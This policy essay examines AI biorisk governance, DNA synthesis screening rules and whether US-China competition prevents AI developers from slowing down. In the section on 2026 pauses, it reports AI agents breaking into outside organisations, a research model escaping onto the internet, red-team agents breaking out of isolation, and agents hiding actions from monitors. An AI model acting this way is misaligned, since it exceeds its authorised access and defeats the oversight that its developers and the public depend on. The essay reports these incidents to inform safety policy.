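There is no good evidence that competition caused these delays. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* offers a simpler explanation, that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until the trouble over Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face revived official interest. If so, officials neglected the protections rather than deciding to trade them for speed, though the public is equally exposed either way.

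The White House issued its new policy on 5 November 2026. Like the old framework, it relies on the government's power over research money, but it no longer takes the suppliers' word:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that screening works | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, tests both screening systems and suppliers |
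| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers should report them | Operators of verified screening systems report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |

Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost two and a half years after Trump ordered the old framework replaced.

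*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers *Science*'s interviews with biosecurity experts, who welcomed the policy but had reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was pleased that the government had acted but objected that shorter sequences remain unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones.

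The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover companies, individuals or laboratories without federal funding. NTI sees little reason for a supplier that serves only these customers to pay for screening. Even a small gap matters, because an attacker can look for it. If 90% of suppliers screened and caught 95% of dangerous orders, screening would catch an attacker who chose a supplier at random about 86% of the time, but would never catch one who found a supplier that doesn't screen.

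Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes another policy, dated July 2026, which bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could make a biological agent more harmful or harder to treat, with potentially serious consequences for society. Institutions must now review all their life-science research for such risks, where earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. The policy also prohibits some collaborations with countries of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it also calls for monitoring the dangers from AI.

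### Looser on models, stricter on materials?

By November 2026, federally funded biologists had to follow more federal safety rules than companies whose AI models advise biologists. Who bears the burden of the rules explains this difference at least as well as rivalry with China does.

ChinaTalk points out that DNA suppliers pay for most of the screening, so it hardly slows AI development. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They gave up little by supporting a rule that binds another industry, but that is not a reason to oppose the rule.

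The suppliers also want binding rules. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so, as in the race models, a company that skips it may win the sale. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary cooperation can't protect the public when one supplier's failure undermines everyone else's work. The White House has accepted part of this argument. According to NTI, the preamble to the November policy notes that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. Frontier developers face the same problem, but the administration has relied on voluntary agreements in their case.

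American politicians also appeal to competition when they argue for stricter biology rules. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, promoted the screening bill he is pursuing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as a way to "ensure American leadership in biosecurity", according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier in the American market, regardless of who funds the buyer.

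*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind screening to rare bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support, and recent biosecurity incidents. It also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That could matter a great deal in China, which has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers by ChinaTalk's count.

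The US government names China much more readily in its biotechnology rules than in its AI orders. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 to bar certain US investments in Chinese biotechnology, and that the government is due to list "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December under the BIOSECURE Act. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* traces such measures to worries about dependence on Chinese medicine ingredients, the loss of America's lead in biotechnology, and biosecurity, which here includes Chinese access to Americans' genetic data. Keeping money and contracts away from Chinese companies may ease those worries, but it doesn't stop anyone from ordering a dangerous genetic sequence.

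Rivalry gave the administration an argument against binding rules on models and sometimes one for binding rules on biology. It can't explain the timing of the biology rules, because it continued throughout the year and a half in which the administration first left the rules on DNA screening in doubt and then tightened them.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Governments are also large customers and can press a developer to loosen limits that no law requires. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Within hours, OpenAI made public an agreement to supply models for use on classified networks. By its own account, OpenAI has many of the same concerns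 as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement gives the military too much freedom, including to surveil American citizens.

The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, not biology, and is no reason to think that the government wants weaker biological safeguards. It does illustrate how competition weakens the effect of one company's refusal. The department could punish Anthropic and still have a supplier, because another company was ready the same day. Anthropic also benefited, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days.

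A similar dispute could arise over biology, because people who work on defences against biological weapons have to ask dangerous questions. So far, the companies have granted this kind of access willingly. Hindustan Times reported that in May 2026 OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that supports vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and extends access to government partners.

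### China's frameworks and its safety association

A government can hold back its own companies during a race, as China did in 2023. Chinese developers delayed chatbot launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They released a number of major products once the rules took effect that August.

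The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the country's AI safety framework, published in September 2024 and expanded a year later. Both versions describe a future in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, and the second added "preventing loss of control" to its principles. Both also list the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. The 2024 version advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data, which is the safeguard that remains most effective after a model's weights are released. But both versions are guidance, and Chinese developers don't have to publish any biological testing to comply.

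China also has a counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that as of June 2025 the association did not test models itself and mainly represented China in international discussions. Several of its member institutes did run tests, including tests of whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

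International competition seems to have both encouraged the association and limited it. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to give China a part in the global discussions of AI that other countries had begun to hold through their own institutes. They also note that this arrangement avoids binding safety requirements, which could have made Chinese developers less competitive.

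Later Chinese rules are stricter, but they concern other dangers. In May 2026, three government bodies issued rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The rules require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

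American progress in AI has given Chinese officials another reason for caution. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. A rival's model can therefore lead a government to demand more protection, although the threat in this case was cyberattacks.

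### American states, Europe and Britain

California and New York have passed laws that require safety reports from frontier AI developers. California did so even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so competition alone does not settle policy. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, expects that matching laws in several big states would amount to a national standard.

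Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The state laws partly address this criticism, but they mainly require disclosure, so a developer can comply without meeting any fixed minimum for biological testing. California is also considering a DNA bill, AB 1864, which would require screening within the state.

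The European Union goes further in regulating models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons among those risks. Competition has affected Europe too. Axios reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament had agreed to weaken and delay some of the bloc's AI rules, at a time when Europe wanted to attract start-ups and get access to models such as Mythos. The delay applies to AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and leaves the duty to assess biological risks in place.

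In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reported. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and aims to give the lab access to its models.

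Three close competitors have agreed to support the same laboratory. But if OpenAI and Anthropic pay everything they have offered, two-thirds of the lab's money will come from companies whose models it may have to criticise.

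## Whether one company or country can slow down

The US government keeps most of its AI safety rules voluntary, partly because officials believe that China would not slow down if the United States did. Companies reason similarly about one another. If they are right, a developer that ran longer biological tests would fall too far behind unless an agreement also bound its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much a pause sets a developer back.

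### The argument against slowing down

David Sacks put American companies' lead over China at six to nine months. If those companies stopped for a year to improve their tests and safeguards, Chinese developers would, on his figures, catch up before the year was over and then move ahead. The pause would delay dangerous abilities only somewhat, and the companies that developed them first would answer to an authoritarian government, publish fewer safety tests and perhaps give the model weights away. American defenders would also lose the warning they get when a new danger appears first in an American model.

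Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in AI talks with China. In November 2026 he said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dario Amodei wants a slower pace but accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead.

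The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States, usually described as AI far more capable than people.
2. China would keep its speed if the United States slowed down.
3. Any slowdown long enough to be useful would use up the lead.
4. The world would be more dangerous with China in front.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely treat AI as a powerful technology they can govern, and that since early 2026 they have pushed to build it into every industry as a new source of growth. This aim differs from reaching superintelligence first.

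Beijing's decisions about chips also suggest that it is not in a hurry. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top AI chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the Chinese chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were still few. A government that thought every month counted would probably have bought the chips. Beijing might still be racing, but over a decade, and could accept slower progress in 2026 so that China can make its own chips later.

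Chinese companies seem more like they are racing. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. The cards are made for gaming and design work and are just weak enough to escape the export rules. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military also wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. The first premise is therefore partly true, but it matters less for biology than for military power, because a model built to help drug companies can give dangerous advice even if its developer never wanted superintelligence.

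### Chips, copying and the size of the lead

Chinese developers owe much of their speed to American technology, contrary to the second premise, which treats China's speed as independent of America's. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives to use about 300 rented servers.

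Chinese developers also copy other models by training on their outputs, a method called distillation. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, roughly twice the actual gap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half of the distance. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

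If American companies released better models more slowly, Chinese companies that learn from those models' answers would have less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too. Holding a finished model back for testing also delays when rivals can start copying it. This wouldn't protect the American lead forever, because once Chinese models caught up, their developers could continue with their own methods, though with a sixteenth of the computing power.

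Washington can also lengthen the lead. When it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

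80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended such sales by arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Someone could consistently hold both views by valuing that dependence more than a few months of lead, but they couldn't then treat a few months as decisive when the question is safety testing.

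Chip controls also strain diplomatic relations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes a race safer only if hostility doesn't rise proportionally more than the lead does.

### How much of the lead testing would use

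The third premise depends on the length of the delay. The table compares several delays with a six-month lead over China and with the seven weeks that the top model typically stays in first place on Epoch AI's index:

| Delay | Length | Share of a six-month lead | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 | 11 days | 6% | 22% |
| Outside testing of the length AEF-1 often calls for | 4 weeks | 15% | 57% |
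| Laboratory work in the 2025 novice trial | 8 weeks | 31% | 114% |
| The same trial from first session to publication | 34 weeks | 131% | 486% |

Sacks's argument is sound against the last of these but weak against the first two. If the government required the same four weeks of every American developer, none would fall behind the others, and the American lead over China would shrink by about a seventh.

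Even that overstates the time lost, because a company can test one model while it trains the next. A four-week delay before each release then puts every model on the market four weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate. They do accumulate if the company stops training during each delay. If it finished four generations of models a year and stopped for four weeks before each, it would lose 16 weeks in the first year, more than half of a six-month lead. People who say that the United States can't risk slowing down rarely specify which kind of delay they mean.

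Defenders would lose some warning time if American models came out later, but much less than four weeks if the developer shared its test results with them before release.

The fourth premise, that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous, is mostly about which government could use superior AI to coerce others. For biological misuse, who leads matters less than whether anyone offers a dangerous model without safeguards. An American developer that spends an extra month on biological tests protects the public from its own model for that month, and perhaps for longer if the tests reveal a weakness. The delay doesn't cause a Chinese company to publish a dangerous model without safeguards any earlier.

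### Does talk of a race help create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that merely describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and that an actual race could also raise the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that American insistence that such a drive existed could create one.

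The effect could build up in stages, even if neither side lies. American officials say that China is racing for dominance, and use this to justify chip controls and faster development. Chinese officials conclude from the controls that the United States wants to hold China back, and put more money into chips and models. American officials then cite that spending as proof that they were right.

China had its own reasons to compete, though. In 2017, before most of the American talk of a race, it announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies would want better models in any case. There is no way to measure how much calmer language would have changed the past decade. The argument is more persuasive about policy than about the origins of the competition. Once people accept that any delay helps China, they have a ready reason to reject a proposal for four weeks of testing,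 whatever effect the four weeks would actually have.

### What happened when companies paused in 2026

Four decisions in 2026 partly tested the fear of falling behind. Two of them interrupted OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Training resumed, and Astra began rolling out on 3 September |
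| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations, by August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during cyber tests | Several weeks for the training | Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | A research model that got onto the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
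| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Open-ended | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |

The August dates for OpenAI come from *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, a month after disclosing the break-ins. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

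OpenAI has given the most detail about its September pause. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gave 20 September, which fits the 11-day length of the pause. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

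Eleven days was therefore long enough to find and repair weaknesses. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders have less evidence that the repairs were complete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

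Anthropic took sole first place on Artificial Analysis's index during OpenAI's September pause. On 7 September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra were tied for first with 53 points, and by 29 September Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that stopped OpenAI's training, so it must have trained the model before the incident. Anthropic had also paused some of its own training in August and still took the lead within weeks.

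The gap with China didn't visibly shrink either. After Opus 5.5 came out, estimates still put Chinese models six to seven months behind. Such estimates are far too rough to detect a loss of 11 days, and a delay in training may not show up until a later model. They show at most that short pauses did no obvious damage.

The cases are also an imperfect test of slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in the same summer, so their August pauses probably overlapped and set each company back less relative to the other than pausing alone would have. Both companies also continued some of their work during the pauses.

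Each pause came after a company saw its own models act without authorisation, and most of the cases involved hacking or an escape onto the internet. Other organisations had already suffered break-ins, and regulators were paying attention. None of the triggers was biological. A biological danger would more likely first appear as a worrying test result that experts could dispute, with no victim or intruder to investigate. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop after an incident and remain among the leaders, but it is still unknown whether one would stop because of an ambiguous laboratory trial.

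### Calls to slow down together

If each company fears that pausing alone will help its rivals, the obvious solution is to pause together. In a July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies called for joint pacing. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted his support.

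Chinese state media rejected the idea within days. According to CNA, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering".

The accusation makes little sense if it is about pacing alone, since American companies that slowed down would give Chinese companies time to catch up. It makes more sense when advocates of pacing also want to deny China chips, because slowing China down would let the United States slow down without losing its lead. Amodei does want to keep American advantages away from China, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the two proposals as a package. China could hardly be expected to welcome a plan that slows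 both countries and keeps the United States ahead.

China Daily also objected that a global framework without China is not global. This objection is easier to answer, because Amodei's third step requires Chinese participation and the two governments announced talks within two weeks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Bessent was preparing for AI talks with China while the US government was rejecting calls for a slowdown. He told Axios in mid-September that the United States would discuss shared risks with China and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models, according to ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). He met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the September talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

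After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the next exchange would take place by November.

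The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said both leaders wanted regulation, Mint reports, though he spoke against "globalist regulation" at the same summit. None of these public accounts includes a commitment on biological weapons.

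The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That was the most relevant item for biological safeguards. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists AI help with bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

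The Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Wallstreetcn, set out a somewhat different agenda: agreeing what counts as a major risk, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving China and other countries a fuller part in AI governance. The first two would be useful for biology. At present, a Chinese developer could consider safe a model that OpenAI would rate High, and neither government would have broken an agreement.

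American analysts had low expectations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. If Chan is right about that, a lead can make cooperation easier, as well as giving the leader something to protect.

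### What an agreement on biological risk would need

A narrow agreement could focus on terrorists and other non-state attackers. Neither government would benefit if such an attacker released a pathogen, which could spread to both countries. Bessent named non-state actors among the main risks on which he wanted a common understanding, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Unofficial talks have also covered the subject. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, discusses the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks.

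However, a rule that required classifiers or banned the release of weights would fall mainly on Chinese companies. A fairer rule would limit what a novice can achieve with the model in the form available to attackers, and let each developer decide how to meet that limit. Developers of closed models could use classifiers, while developers of open models would need to filter the training data or delay publishing the weights.

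Each government would also want to check that the other's companies complied, but without letting foreign officials examine its own companies' models. Checking is easiest for models with open weights, such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI has tested. Chinese testers can't run Claude or Astra themselves, so the United States would have to offer something in return.

Chinese testers could check a closed American model without seeing its weights by putting an agreed set of questions to it through its ordinary service and counting how many it answered. But a good list of dangerous questions is sensitive, because it reveals what a government thinks an attacker needs to know. Thousands of probing questions also look like an attempt at distillation. The two sides could use questions about harmless stand-in organisms, or have a third party run the test and report only whether the model passed. Even then,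 they would learn only about the version on sale that day, not about versions for government customers or how well the company guards its weights.

DNA screening may be easier to verify than anything involving AI models. The American or Chinese government, or a body that both trust, could place disguised orders for harmless fragments of a listed pathogen and see which suppliers filled them. This would expose no AI secrets and would cover the many suppliers in China that American funding rules don't reach.

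The new incident channel could carry biological warnings, but the examples under discussion are mostly cyberattacks and runaway agents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. The most useful biological report might be about a user in the other country who repeatedly asks for help with a pathogen. Sending it would share personal data and might reveal how the company spotted the user. The receiving government might also recognise the user as one of its own scientists.

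### Suspicion about state weapons programmes

An agreement about terrorists wouldn't settle what each government fears from the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing these weapons, but it has no inspectors, and research on defences against a pathogen can look the same from outside as research on using it as a weapon. The same problem arises when governments obtain AI models with fewer biological restrictions for defensive work, as OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme allows for its government partners. Neither American nor Chinese officials could confirm that the other country's laboratories used such a model only for vaccines.

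Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, thinks these doubts could themselves become the main danger. His argument in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on objective facts, that they usually assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and executives say they must stay ahead in AI and shut China out. Some people in the same circles also say the technology has a 10 to 25% chance of ending humanity. China could take its exclusion as a threat, become more suspicious of American intentions in biology too, and prepare a weapon of its own as protection. The United States would then see its fears confirmed. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for defence look to the other like preparation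 for attack.

Paxton also explains why evidence may not correct the mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. It judged the users' intent from technical signs, such as whether a project involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and social ones, such as the user's country and institution. In one case, Claude gave information because the user's research focused explicitly on attenuation (weakening a pathogen). Anthropic had to guess at the purpose of the work even though it could read the conversations. A foreign government that knows only that the work exists will find this much harder.

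There are good reasons to doubt that this chain of events would end in a biological weapon. Paxton himself notes that biological weapons are slower and less predictable than other weapons. A pandemic agent could also kill the attacker's own people, so a country afraid of American AI would get more from chips, cyber weapons or missiles. The Chinese complaints of September were about monopoly, exclusion and economic development, and included no accusation that the United States was planning biological attacks. The argument also doesn't apply to terrorists, whose chances depend on what a model can help them do, not on how governments perceive each other.

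The earlier steps are more plausible. Chinese state media interpreted an American safety proposal as an attempt at domination, as Jervis would have predicted. Such suspicion could block cooperation against terrorists long before it led anyone to build a weapon, because each side might refuse a useful inspection for fear of spying. Paxton's argument therefore gives governments a reason to explain their biodefence work to each other, and perhaps to declare which laboratories use models with fewer restrictions. These declarations would be hard to verify, but the other government could at least check them against its own intelligence.
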